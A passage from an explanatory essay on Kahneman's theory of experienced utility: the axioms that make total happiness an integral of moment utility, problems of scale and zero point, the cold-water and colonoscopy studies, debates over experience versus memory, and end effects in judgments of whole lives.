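total utility = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt.

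Happiness over a period is the area between the curve of moment utility and the zero line, with area below the line counted as negative. The economist Francis Edgeworth sketched the same idea in 1881. He imagined a machine that continually recorded the level of a person's pleasure on a moving surface, so that the area under the trace gave the quantity of happiness.

The theory is normative, meaning it concerns how people ought to evaluate an experience. Kahneman and colleagues wrote that it can be understood either as a standard for judging the past, much as grammar is a standard for speech, or as a description of what a benevolent planner would try to maximise. They limited it to cases where someone has already decided, on other grounds, that pleasure and pain are what matter.

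### The axioms

The theory starts from utility profiles, which record moment utility throughout an experience. Time is measured from the start of the experience, so an hour at a given level of utility counts the same in any year. An experience can also have gaps. For example, a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of slides and stories can count as one outcome, with their profiles joined end to end.

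In the table, f & g means profile f followed by profile g. The sign ≽ means "has at least as much total utility as", and ~ means "has the same total utility as".

| Axiom | In plain words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding a neutral period changes nothing | If n is neutral throughout, f & n ~ f and n & f ~ f |
| 2 | Making a moment better never makes the whole worse | If f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then f ≽ g |
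| 3 | Replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better | If f ≽ g, then f & h ≽ g & h and h & f ≽ h & g; the same holds for strict preference |
| 4 | Raising two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time keeps their ranking | If f ≽ g, then f with c added over some period ≽ g with c added over an equally long period |

Kahneman and colleagues also assume that anyone using the theory can rank all profiles consistently, and that very small changes in moment utility don't make the ranking jump. They then prove two results. The first three axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks profiles by

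∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt,

where v is a function that converts ratings into values. It never falls as the rating rises, and it gives 0 for a neutral moment. Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold exactly when the conversion is unnecessary and the plain integral of the ratings gives the ranking.

### Why the axioms lead to a sum

The third axiom does most of the work. Take an experience divided into three equal periods with ratings x, y and z. By this axiom, a better first period improves the whole, whatever happens in the other two. W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that a ranking with this kind of independence must, under mild conditions, come from scoring each period separately and adding the scores:

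V₁(x) + V₂(y) + V₃(z).

The first axiom makes the three scoring functions identical. A period rated 5 followed by two neutral periods has the same total as two neutral periods followed by a period rated 5, because removing the neutral time leaves only the period rated 5 in both cases. So V₁(5) equals V₃(5), and the same reasoning applies to the middle period and every other rating. The second axiom ensures that a higher rating never gets a lower score. Dividing the experience into shorter and shorter periods then turns the sum into an integral.

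It follows that the order of the moments makes no difference. Total utility depends only on how long a person spends at each level.

The first axiom also rules out the peak-end rule and the plain average as measures of total utility. If a neutral period follows the pain ratings 2-5-8, the sum stays at 15, but the average drops from 5 to 3.75 and the peak-end score from 8 to 4. Under either rule, sitting quietly in the waiting room after a procedure would make the procedure less bad.

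Adding up moments gives weight to how long an experience lasts, which people often neglect when they remember it. An outcome with one hour of pleasure and nine hours of discomfort is good on balance only if the pleasure is, on average, more than nine times as intense as the discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that some addicts feel no regret about their addiction because they remember intense pleasures and mild pains with little regard for how long each lasted.

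### Why the zero matters

Which of two experiences has the higher total happiness can depend on which rating counts as neutral, meaning neither good nor bad. Suppose people rate the pleasantness of each minute from 0 to 10, and one experience lasts ten minutes at 4 while another lasts five minutes at 7. If 0 is neutral, the longer experience has the higher total, 40 to 35. If 3 is neutral, only the points above 3 count, and the shorter experience has the higher total, 20 to 10.

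| Rating for a neutral moment | Total for ten minutes at 4 | Total for five minutes at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | −10 | 10 |

If the neutral rating is 5, the longer experience is unpleasant and every extra minute makes it worse.

The position of zero on the scale matters here because the experiences differ in length. Someone who has the shorter experience also lives through the remaining five minutes. If those minutes are neutral and neutral moments are rated 3, they add 15 to the shorter experience's 35, for a total of 50 against the longer one's 40. When two experiences last equally long, moving the neutral point changes both totals by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

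The total also depends on the units of the ratings. Adding up the ratings for each minute gives 8 for one minute at 8 and 12 for three minutes at 4. But if a feeling rated 8 is four times as strong as one rated 4, the minute at 8 is equivalent to four minutes at 4 and should count for more than three. The function v is meant to correct for this. One way to find it is to ask how long a milder feeling must last to matter as much as a stronger one. Health economists make this kind of judgment when they treat ten years of survival on dialysis as equal to eight years in perfect health, an example Kahneman and Riis use to explain the idea in *Living, and thinking about it*.

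Comparing different people's ratings requires them to use the scale in similar ways. Some evidence suggests that they do for pain. In the 1996 colonoscopy study, 53 patients gave no ratings during the procedure, and an observer estimated their discomfort every minute instead. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later judgments. This gives some support for comparing one colonoscopy with another, but little reason to think that people can compare a colonoscopy with a different kind of bad experience, such as being humiliated.

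### From theory to measurement

Kahneman and Riis estimate that a psychological moment lasts up to about three seconds, which gives a person some 20,000 moments in a waking day. Nobody could rate them all, so researchers use experience sampling and let each answer stand for an equal share of the day. If someone is awake for 16 hours and their answers average 2 points above neutral, their estimated total for the day is 32 point-hours.

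Kahneman's objective happiness is an average rather than a total, but both rank periods of the same length in the same order. He also described a rougher version that requires no fine-grained scale, in a passage quoted in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'* (Alexandrova, 2005). In his example, Helen was objectively happy in March if she spent most of the month doing things she would rather have continued than stopped, little time in situations she wanted to escape, and not too much time in a neutral state.

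Researchers can also sometimes compare groups without knowing how far apart the points on the scale are. If rich people spend a larger share of their time than poor people above every point on the scale, the rich are better off by this measure however the points are spaced. If the rich have more wonderful moments and also more terrible ones, the comparison depends on how much better a 6 is than a 5, and how much worse a 1 is than a 2.

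Constant prompts burden participants, and Alexandrova notes that the people who volunteer for such studies may be unusual. Kahneman and his co-authors (2004) proposed the day reconstruction method as an alternative in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*. A researcher can multiply a person's rating of each episode of the previous day by its length, then add the results. An hour's commute rated −1, eight hours of work rated 0.5 and a two-hour dinner rated 3 add up to 9.

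This procedure counts duration even if people would have ignored it when judging the whole day. But a quarrel over coffee might still lower the rating someone later gives the entire dinner. The reports of 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. This match supports using the method to describe how groups of people feel during different activities, but it is weaker evidence that the method recovers what any one woman felt.

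### One scale for every feeling

The calculation needs a single number for each moment. Kahneman and Riis admit that this may be too much to ask of untrained people. They would have to rate headaches, pangs of guilt, beautiful music and the pleasure of hope on one scale, and weigh them against each other when they occur together. But Kahneman and Riis reply that ordinary questions about happiness and life satisfaction are similarly demanding. They also argue that people and animals constantly have to decide whether to approach or avoid things, so the brain must have some common scale for comparing experiences.

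On this view, a researcher could ask people whether they are impatient for their situation to end or would prefer it to continue. Alexandrova objects that this isn't the same as asking whether the situation is pleasant, since someone may enjoy the high from a drug and still wish to escape it. Conversely, a father sitting up with a sick child may have no wish to leave, even though the night is miserable. People's ability to choose shows that they can weigh considerations against each other, but pleasure may be only one of them.

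A single number also hides mixed feelings. Kahneman accepted that separate brain systems seem to produce good and bad feelings and can be active together, but he thought one value per moment was still useful. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that evidence alone can settle how to compare the pleasure of eating chocolate with the sadness a person feels while eating it. If the two cancel out, the moment gets a zero, the same as a minute in a queue spent feeling neither. This might be acceptable for calculating a total, but somebody has to decide how much pleasure offsets a given amount of sadness.

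The zero point raises a further difficulty over long periods. Mitrouchev imagines a woman who becomes rich enough to afford caviar and no longer gets the same pleasure from tuna. Suppose her rating of a tuna lunch falls from 2 to 0. The rating alone can't show whether she enjoys the lunch less, in which case the total should fall, or enjoys it as much as ever but now expects more before she calls a lunch good. Kahneman called the second possibility a satisfaction treadmill, because the person's standards rise while their feelings stay the same.

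Kahneman and colleagues held that the neutral feeling itself stays constant, which is plausible within a medical procedure or an afternoon in the laboratory. They conceded that the scale probably changes between infancy and adulthood, but they gave no test to tell when it has.

### Does the order really make no difference?

Most people would say that the order of events matters. For example, a heavy lunch is better after a tennis match than before it. Kahneman and colleagues agree, but they apply the third axiom to feelings, not events. If lunch makes the tennis unpleasant, people will rate those moments lower, which lowers the total. Hope and dread also count toward the total at the moments when people feel them.

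This reply handles the common examples by requiring the ratings to include every after-effect and every anticipation. It doesn't answer someone who thinks order matters in itself. Suppose one afternoon is rated 2-5-8 and another 8-5-2, where higher numbers are better. The first set of ratings already includes any enjoyment of the improvement, so the two afternoons have equal total utility. A person who still considers the first afternoon better rejects the axiom, and more careful measurement can't change that. Mitrouchev regards this axiom and the equal weighting of early and late moments as the most doubtful parts of the theory, and they are more doubtful when applied to the shape of a whole life than to an afternoon.

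Economists usually allow people to give later pleasures less weight. Kahneman and colleagues think this discounting makes sense for a person deciding now, who cares more about tomorrow than next year, but not for total utility, which isn't judged from any particular moment. They add that discounting favours habits, many of them self-destructive, that bring immediate benefits and long-term harm.

### What other people expect a summary to contain

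If an overall judgment were meant to be a total of moments, someone trying to guess it would want to know how the moments felt and how many there were. In *Lay intuitions about overall evaluations of experiences*, Cojuharenco (2007) tested what people ask. Some participants listened to Moldovan folk music, tasted pieces of chocolate or looked at pleasant or disturbing pictures. They rated each item from 0 to 100, then rated the whole experience. Other participants guessed the overall rating and earned money if they came close. They weren't told how long the experience had lasted, but they could ask the person who had it a limited number of questions.

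Guessers often asked about the ratings of individual items, and of these questions, they considered those about the average and the most common rating the most informative. They seldom asked how long the experience was, and they didn't think of combining the peak with the end. Most also asked about other things, such as the music's rhythm, whether the listener was generally depressed, and whether the music would suit a romantic dinner. In the music experiment, 66% of guessers asked questions of at least two kinds, and only 22% asked only about the ratings.

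The table compares the guesses with those that two simple rules would have produced.

| Experience | Correct guesses | By averaging all the ratings | By peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 10 of 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Chocolate | 26 of 48 | 24 | 12 |
| Pleasant pictures | 15 of 48 | 37 | About half |
| Disturbing pictures | 13 of 52 | 42 | About half |

The average would have been a much better guide to the pictures than the guessers' own methods. However, in each of the last three experiments, the guessers tried to guess the ratings of only four people, so these success rates could easily have been different with another four.

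The guessers' lack of interest in duration doesn't count against the integral as a standard, because they were predicting what someone else had said, not deciding what that person should have said. A scale that stops at 100 also hardly suggests a total. Their other questions, such as those about rhythm, are more relevant. Rhythm belongs to a whole piece of music, so a listener's view of it may not appear in any single rating. The guessers evidently expected people to draw on more than a record of moments.

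### Overruling the person's own verdict

Alexandrova argues that people are often right to do so. She imagines being elated when a rival fails, then looking back with shame and deciding that the elation wasn't really happiness. A mountaineer may conclude that a long and gruelling climb was as good as life gets, however he would have rated it at the time. In an example from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, a woman lives happily with a partner who is secretly using her, and must later decide whether those were good years.

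People usually defend subjective measures of happiness by saying that each person is the best judge of their own life. Alexandrova objects that Kahneman relies on people's judgment when he collects their ratings, but disregards it when he gives every moment equal weight. A man who values his family above his garden may want an hour with his children to count for more than an equally pleasant hour of weeding.

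A defender of the method could answer that shame is unpleasant, so it will lower the person's later ratings and therefore the total. Alexandrova replies that this assigns the change to the wrong period. The woman may be miserable after discovering the deception, but her judgment is about the earlier years. Although Alexandrova accepts that the discovery can't alter how those years felt, it can alter the woman's assessment of how well her life was going then.

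Alexandrova's argument is convincing against using objective happiness as a complete measure of wellbeing, but it is a weaker defence of the preference for the longer trial in the cold-water experiment. The students who preferred that trial hadn't found any value in the extra pain, and they tended to misremember how cold the water had been. Alexandrova recognises that memory is unreliable, and sees a trade-off between accuracy about moments and the chance to reflect. She suggests, among other things, showing people the record of their ratings and letting them revise the result in light of their values. They would then at least know how long the bad parts had lasted.

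She also thinks the right measure depends on the setting. In a colonoscopy, reducing pain may be the only aim that matters, so the total is the right measure. In a court, fairness matters more than how pleasant the participants find the proceedings. Support for disabled people falls between these cases, because comfort, dignity and autonomy all matter.

Kahneman's claims varied. In 1999 he wrote that policy should aim to increase objective wellbeing rather than satisfaction, but in the preface to the same volume he and his colleagues said that quality of life could not be reduced to the balance of pleasure and pain. By 2000, in *Experienced Utility and Objective Happiness*, he described objective happiness as one significant part of a good life. *Back to Bentham?* was also cautious about policy. It argued that if people's choices don't maximise their experienced utility, the claim that they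 know what is good for them is weaker, but the value of freedom and the danger of abused power are still good reasons not to interfere.

Kahneman and Riis later recommended measuring experience and evaluation separately. French people report lower life satisfaction than Americans, but Kahneman and Riis knew of no evidence that daily life feels worse in France, and thought the French might just judge and talk about their lives differently. They cite a 2002 study by Oishi in which Japanese-American students reported lower wellbeing than white American students when looking back, but about the same when asked in the moment. They also withdrew the earlier view that a person's overall evaluation is merely a flawed indicator of objective happiness, because people care deeply about the story of their lives. According to *Happiness fast and slow?* (Frijters, 2024), Kahneman had come to think by 2018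 that this story was what mattered.

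## Whether the experience or the memory should count

A student who has been through both cold-water trials asks to repeat the longer one. He will feel everything he would have felt in the short trial, then another 30 seconds of milder pain. Whether he is making a mistake depends on what makes an experience good or bad for the person who has it. One answer is that only how he feels at each moment counts. Another is that the right standard is his considered judgement afterwards, and a third is that it is what he would choose if he knew all the relevant facts. Some people hold that several of these standards count and none always overrides the others.

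### Counting the moments

The case for counting the experience is unusually simple here because the long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more, so they can be compared without adding up the pain. *QALYs Versus Experience* (Kahneman, 2008), the text of a 2007 lecture, uses two colonoscopy patients to make the same point. The first patient's procedure lasted 8 minutes and the second's lasted 22, and the second patient had more pain at every level of intensity. Kahneman thought any observer would agree that the second patient had the worse time. Yet the first patient remembered his procedure as worse, because it had ended while he was in severe pain.

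Comparisons like these also don't depend on rating scales having equal steps. Wodak (2018) argues in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?* that nobody is justified in assuming that equal steps on a wellbeing scale represent equal differences in wellbeing. However unequal the steps are, 90 seconds of pain can't add up to less than its first 60 seconds.

Kahneman and his co-authors called the students' preference a mistake. In *More pain or less?* (1996), the philosopher John Broome also argues against adding the extra pain. He asks whether a surgeon who has finished a painful procedure should stop at once or let the pain tail off, so that the patient judges the whole procedure less bad. He thinks she should stop at once, because pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it and whenever it comes in an episode.

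Broome treats pleasure differently from pain. A concert that finishes soon after its best piece may please a listener more than one that continues with pleasant but less exciting music. Broome would let the listener have the shorter concert. He argues that enjoyment matters because it is good for the person enjoying it, so that person's own valuation should decide. He compares this with the common view that people have a duty not to create a life full of pain but no duty to create a happy one.

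He admits that this asymmetry probably can't be worked out coherently. Mixed experiences are one difficulty. If a climber treasures a day on a mountain partly because it was hard, it is unclear whether her valuation covers the pain in her hands or only the view from the top.

### Trusting the person's verdict

A person looking back can take account of things that no single moment contains. Alexandrova's mountaineer, who calls a gruelling climb as good as life gets, may know perfectly well how much it hurt. Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, who, according to legend, struggled all his life to master his craft and got no reward for it. He may have felt worse from moment to moment than someone with an unremarkable life, but he might still have preferred his own life. On this view, a record of how he felt at each moment would leave out the purpose of his struggle.

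The cold-water student has also reached a verdict, but he probably hasn't considered it properly, since students tended to misremember how cold the water had been. The mountaineer could look through a full record of his pain and stand by his judgement, whereas the student might change his mind after seeing such a record. Anyone who defends retrospective verdicts therefore has good reason to count only those made by people who know what happened, including how long it lasted, and have had time to reflect. The experiment doesn't show which trial the students would have preferred under those conditions.

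Some philosophers deny that the preference must rest on a false memory. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Broome's explanation and offers other interpretations of the data, each involving a different value relevant to how to treat someone else. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) supports her with evidence from the science of pain. A student might, for example, care about leaving an ordeal calmly. This would fit the finding that students who felt more relief were more likely to choose the long trial. It fits less well with the students' later reports that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall.

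Perrett (1999) argues in *Preferring more pain to less* that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma for doctors but may have surprising implications for everyday assumptions about pain.

### Choosing with full information

A defender of informed preference lets the person decide but corrects for ignorance. This position is appealing because nobody else has to tell the student what to care about.

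Most students who chose the long trial might switch if the researchers told them that its first 60 seconds were the same as the short trial, that it then added 30 seconds of pain, and that they would probably remember it as less bad. When Kahneman asked people to compare written descriptions of the episodes, nearly everyone chose the shorter one. But some of the students already knew that the long trial was longer, and they might keep to their choice. Someone who counts only how each moment feels would still call that a mistake, while a defender of informed preference would have to accept it.

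Health economists face a similar choice when they value treatments. They use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. One way to find the fraction is to ask people how many years of life they would give up to be in perfect health. In *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, Dolan and Kahneman (2008) argue that such methods measure decision utility and are unlikely to give meaningful data about how experiences feel. They urge economists to develop measures that focus more directly on experienced utility.

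Kahneman argued in his lecture that healthy people's answers about blindness mostly express fear, because they aren't experiencing it. He said the question also makes them concentrate on the condition and imagine a patient who is always thinking about it, an error he and David Schkade named the focusing illusion. Real patients laugh at jokes, enjoy meals and get annoyed with politicians, and they generally value their own state more highly than the public does. Kahneman made exceptions for chronic pain, depression and loud noise, which people adapt to poorly because they can't stop attending to them.

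Asking people who have lived both with and without a condition may not solve the problem, because they may remember the condition as worse than current patients find it. Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied people with a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. As Kahneman describes the results, current patients were in about as good a mood as healthy people, but former patients, who had had the operation reversed, remembered living with a colostomy as a terrible time. When the researchers asked about trading length of life for health, former patients attached twice as large a loss to a colostomy as current patients did.

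Former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, but their valuations still differed from those of current patients. Current patients also seem to have misremembered, because they recalled being much happier before the operation than healthy people actually were. Having had an experience is therefore not enough to make a preference informed. But the former patients may have been partly right, because a colostomy might restrict someone's life in ways that matter to them without lowering their average mood.

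### How Kahneman changed his mind

Kahneman at first favored the experience over the memory. He believed that anyone with a full record of an experience could evaluate it better than the person who had lived through it. By 2007 he had, with some regret, given up this view for what he called a hybrid model, in which both people's feelings in daily life and their satisfaction with their lives matter. The two correlate at about 0.4, or perhaps 0.6 after correction for measurement error, so neither can substitute for the other.

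To measure daily experience, he proposed the U-index, the share of a person's time in which their strongest feeling is negative. It averaged about 18% for American women and 14% in Denmark. Researchers don't need to know how much stronger the negative feeling is than any positive one, but the index therefore counts an hour of mild irritation the same as an hour of despair.

Kahneman concluded that no single number can express the utility of an experience or a state of health. He wanted researchers to report several measures and leave policymakers to weigh them. He and Dolan argue more one-sidedly for experienced utility in their article, but the two positions are compatible, because economists who have measured only preferences need better measures of experience even if preferences also count.

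In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman also took both sides seriously. "I am my remembering self," he wrote, in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2011), and he described the experiencing self as "like a stranger to me". But he did not claim that his remembering self was always right about what was good for him. Drawing on the cold-water study, he warned that "we cannot fully trust our preferences to reflect our interests", in a passage quoted in Patheos' *Irrational with Respect to What?*.

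In later interviews, Kahneman put more weight on what people want. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he said he had left happiness research partly because people don't try to maximise happiness, but "want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives". According to Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don’t really want to be happy*, time with friends does a lot for people's everyday happiness, but those pursuing long-term goals don't necessarily make room for it. By 2022, Kahneman said he had given up happiness only as the complete answer, had not replaced it with life satisfaction, and didn't know how to solve the problem.

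Paul Dolan objected to Kahneman that people may want satisfaction without it being better for them, since they often misjudge how their goals will make them feel. He also doubted that the wish was so widespread. Of a few hundred students he had asked at the London School of Economics, about 60% would choose high life satisfaction and 40% would rather be happy from day to day. Students at one university can't represent everyone, but a split like this makes it harder to base a theory of wellbeing on what people want.

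### Is a better memory worth having?

The cold-water student does gain something by choosing the long trial, since he will probably have a less unpleasant memory. The Patheos article defends this choice by asking why people should choose by how they think they ought to record their experiences, when they know how their memories really work. Kahneman and colleagues' answer to this defence was that the students had chosen the long trial because they thought it had hurt less, not because they wanted a better memory.

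This reply counts against the students' reasoning, but it doesn't show that they were worse off, because people can benefit from something they chose for a bad reason. The dispute is easier to follow if we separate whether a memory is accurate, whether having it is worth anything, and who is entitled to decide.

An accurate memory is not always more valuable than an inaccurate one. Someone may get years of pleasure from a flattering memory of a dull holiday, and none from an accurate memory of a good one if they never think about it. Read distinguishes remembered utility from the pleasure or pain of remembering, which counts like any other feeling when moment-by-moment utility is added up.

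In the cold-water experiment, the feelings that come from remembering a trial would count for little. Discomfort averaged about 7 during the extra half-minute, which adds 3.5 point-minutes of pain. To offset that, a student would have to spend, say, seven minutes thinking about the long trial and feel half a point better throughout than if he were thinking about the short one. Few students are likely to do that. For a wedding or a long journey, which people may recall for decades, the pleasure of remembering could easily outweigh the added discomfort.

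The value of remembering also differs from person to person. Kahneman said in 2018 that he almost never went back to old photographs on purpose and had little sympathy with the idea of reliving a holiday. Someone who looks through their holiday photographs every winter has more reason to choose a holiday for its memories.

Knowing what is good for the student does not determine who should decide. An experimenter may be sure that the short trial is better for the student and still have no right to overrule him. The experimenter can correct the student's false beliefs about the trials and then let him choose, just as a doctor can explain a procedure but still needs the patient's consent.

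### The holiday nobody remembers

Kahneman devised a thought experiment to find out how much people care about an experience apart from their memory of it. As HuffPost describes it, you plan a perfect holiday, knowing that at the end you will lose all your pictures and souvenirs and every memory of the trip. Kahneman asked whether people would still choose the same holiday, and how much they would pay for it compared with an ordinary holiday. The answers can be interpreted in more than one way.

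| Answer | What it suggests | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same holiday at the same price | The person wanted the experience | They seldom revisit memories anyway |
| The same holiday at a lower price | Both the experience and the memory mattered | They dislike the idea of losing their memory |
| A different holiday | They chose the first one partly for its memories | They wanted something to tell their friends |
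| No holiday | They see little value in an experience they will forget | The money could buy something that lasts |

If someone would pay £2,000 for an ordinary holiday and £1,200 for one whose memories would be erased, the £800 difference is roughly what the memories are worth to them, but it doesn't show why they value them. They may look forward to the pleasure of remembering, which counts towards the total of their moment-by-moment experience, or they may want the trip to be part of their life story whether or not they enjoy thinking about it.

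People differ in how much they care about their experiencing selves. One blogger, writing at *The Unreliable Narrator*, was disturbed to find that he treated his with "little more than indifference". Pigliucci (2012), considering a related case of surgery that the patient forgets, was "quite protective" of his experiencing self.

The answers cannot show what ought to count. A person who would stay at home is expressing a preference, and someone who counts moments can object that this person would be giving up a good week. The question may also produce its own focusing illusion. It directs attention to the loss of memory, so people may exaggerate how much this would matter during a week when they would mostly be thinking about the beach or their dinner.

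The question would be more informative if researchers asked people to price both one week and two weeks of the erased holiday. In a 2010 lecture, *The riddle of experience vs memory*, Kahneman observed that a second week as good as the first doubles a holiday's value for the experiencing self but adds very little for the remembering self, because it brings no new memories. People who care about the experience should pay much more for two weeks, unless they expect to get bored. If people would pay hardly any more, a wish for good memories could not explain why, because neither holiday would leave any.

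### Are there really two selves?

In the same lecture, Kahneman called the two selves "very different entities". He told the Association for Psychological Science that the experiencing self does all the living, while the remembering self keeps the memories and makes the decisions. If the two selves were literally separate, the cold-water choice would raise a question of fairness between them, because the remembering self would get a better memory by making the experiencing self keep a hand in cold water for another half-minute.

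The remembering self can't be separated from experience because, as Read points out, recalling an event is itself an experience, and so is looking forward to one. Someone who dreads an operation for a week beforehand and shudders at the memory for a month afterwards is having experiences the whole time. Read suggests that Kahneman's reasoning would also require us to recognise an anticipating self. As we add selves, they look more like things one person does at different times, such as remembering and anticipating.

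The experiencing self also lacks much of what we normally expect of a self. It keeps no memories, so it can't compare two trials or want to repeat one. The student who chooses to repeat a trial has to do both, and he also feels the cold when he puts his hand back in the water.

Without two separate parties, the complaint of unfairness fails, and the student only has to decide, as a matter of prudence, how much pain now is worth a better memory later. Broome's objection to the extra pain still applies, because he thinks pain is bad no matter who feels it. Kahneman's terms are still useful names for two ways of evaluating an experience, but neither way has claims of its own, as a person would.

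### What evidence could settle

Part of the disagreement about the cold-water student is factual. Researchers could show each student the length of both trials and the record of his own discomfort before he chose. If most then switched to the short trial, their informed preference would match the moment-by-moment count in this case. If most still wanted the long trial, it would be much harder to blame the choice on false memories.

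The dial recorded only discomfort, so it may have missed some pleasure as the water warmed. Read warns about this kind of gap. A scale that also measured pleasure might show that relief outweighed the pain for some students. For them, the long trial would be better even if judged by experience rather than memory.

Read also asks whether an episode is independent of the rest of the person's life, meaning that it would add the same utility whenever it happened. A student who left the short trial in pain might avoid cold water for years, while one who left the long trial might not. Researchers could follow both groups and ask them at random moments whether they were thinking about the experiment and how it felt. Read couldn't think of any experience that was clearly independent in this sense, and was certain that a painful colonoscopy was not.

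Suppose a student knows exactly how both trials felt, found no pleasure in the warming water and expects never to think about either trial again. He still wants the longer one because he prefers things to end gently. The longer trial is worse for him if we add up how each moment felt, but better for him if we go by his informed preference. Someone who accepts more than one standard has to decide how much his preference should count against the extra half minute of pain, and further measurements of his pain or memory wouldn't settle that.

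## Endings in judgments of whole lives

Endings influence how people judge whole lives as well as short episodes. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which people rated the lives of invented characters. Some characters died abruptly. Others lived on through some less happy years after a wonderful life, or some less unpleasant years after a terrible one.

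One character, Jen, never married or had children, and was extremely happy until she died instantly and painlessly in a car crash, according to LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a study guide to Kahneman's book. Some participants read that she died at 30 and others that she died at 60. In another version she lived for five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than before. Doubling the length of Jen's life made no difference to how people rated her total happiness, but adding the five years lowered the ratings substantially.

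Participants gave a very happy life a higher rating if it stopped suddenly than if a few mildly pleasant years followed. Diener and colleagues called this the James Dean effect, after the film actor who died in a car crash at 24, soon after he became famous. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it had additional, moderately bad years. This counterpart is named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

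Both results violate temporal monotonicity. To see which rules could produce them, suppose an extremely happy year is worth 9 points, a mildly happy year 4 and a neutral year 0.

| Life | Sum | Mean | (Peak + end) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years at 9 | 270 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 years at 9, then 5 at 4 | 290 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| 60 years at 9 | 540 | 9 | 9 |
| 60 years at 9, then 5 at 4 | 560 | 8.6 | 6.5 |

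Jen's happy life seems no better when it is longer, and it seems worse when milder years are added. The mean and the peak-end score both explain these findings, but the sum explains neither. The same table describes a terrible life if all its values are made negative.

Diener and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker when they put the milder years in the middle of the life than when they put them at the end. The average is the same in both cases, so people must have given extra weight to the ending or to the life's direction rather than simply averaging the years. This comparison can't separate those two explanations, because a life that dips and recovers has a better trend than one that declines.

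### Nothing to forget

The participants had only read a few sentences about Jen's life, so they could not have forgotten its dull stretches or remembered only its most vivid feelings. Forgetting therefore can't explain why 30 extra years of great happiness had no effect on their ratings. This neglect of duration must have come from the way they turned the description into a single rating, as it did when Varey and Kahneman's subjects judged written series of discomfort ratings.

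Kahneman's explanation, quoted from his book in Margin Notes' *Life as a Story*, is that people represented Jen's life by "a prototypical slice of time". Someone who pictures a typical year of Jen's life will picture the same year whether she had 30 such years or 60. Five milder years make the typical year a little less happy, so the whole life seems worse. This account alone doesn't explain why the milder years matter more at the end, but it doesn't require any loss of memory.

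Forgetting may also distort people's memories of their own lives. The studies show only that duration neglect can occur without forgetting, so even someone with a perfect diary might neglect duration.

A short description also leaves a lot for the reader to fill in. Someone who learns that a very happy woman became less happy at 30 may assume that something went wrong, such as an illness or the loss of a friend, and rate her life lower for that reason.

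### Events after death

*Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009) suggests that ratings of a life's happiness measure more than how the life felt. In the study, 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 18 short life stories and rated each life from 0 to 100. All the characters worked hard, had a wife and two children, and died at 75.

One character, Alex, discovered a drug at 35 that cured a painful disease, and the world praised him until he died. In a second version of his story, people learned after his death that the drug caused serious birth defects and had done more harm than good. Another character, Jose, was a political activist who went to prison at 35 and spent the rest of his life there in terrible conditions. In the second version of his story, his country came to regard him as a hero and martyr after he died.

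The students thought Alex's life was worse when the drug proved harmful after his death, and Jose's was better when his country honoured him after his death. They also changed their ratings of the total happiness in each life, by about half as much, although neither man could have felt any effect of these events. Rozin and Stellar suggest this may be a halo effect, in which a general opinion of a life influences more specific judgments about it. They also think some students may not have taken "total happiness" to mean a sum of felt happiness.

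Either possibility would affect how to interpret the ratings of Jen's life. People who gave her longer life a lower score for total happiness may have thought less of her life as a whole and let that opinion influence their answer, without believing that she experienced less happiness.

Rozin and Stellar also tested whether students had rated lives higher just because they made better stories. They asked 38 other students how engaging each life would be as a book or film. The version of Jose's life that included his later fame scored highest, at 73, although the first group had rated it the second-worst life, at 41. The lowest score, 22, went to the life of a man who raised his family in a small town and went fly-fishing, which the first group had rated second best. Across the stories, ratings of how engaging and how good a life was were almost uncorrelated (0.06). However, each student in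 the first group had read both versions of Alex's and Jose's lives, which may have made the added events more noticeable.

### Rising and falling lives

People could be right to care about how a life ends, even if they are bad at adding up the wellbeing in its years. Hersch and Weltman (2022) list several philosophers who deny that lifetime wellbeing is just the sum of wellbeing at each moment. Many of them start from the idea that an improving life is preferable to a declining one. Dorsey (2015) describes a man who suffers disease and disability in childhood but later rises to the top of a prestigious advertising firm. Dorsey thinks we would prefer this life to one with the same success and misfortune in reverse order.

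David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) similarly compares a life that rises from a deprived childhood to a peaceful retirement with one that falls from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age. Velleman stipulates that every moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, but expects most people to prefer the rising life. He presents this as a plausible intuition and did not survey anyone.

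Velleman adds that if lifetime wellbeing were a sum, a happy childhood would be like money in the bank, limiting how badly the life could turn out. But people who have read the first chapters of a biography don't think its subject is already "fifteen years to the good". A defender of the sum could reply that early happiness does put a life ahead, and that readers pay little attention to this because they want to know what happens next.

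Michael Slote had earlier explained such preferences by arguing that some periods of life matter more than others. He compared a politician who gains power late in life, after years without it, with one who holds the same office in his youth, does as much good and then loses it permanently. Slote thought most people would call the first man more fortunate, and concluded that events late in life naturally carry more weight. He also thought that people give less weight to the successes and misfortunes of youth, and to the achievements and failures of extreme old age, than to those of mature adulthood, as Adrian Piper recounts in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*.

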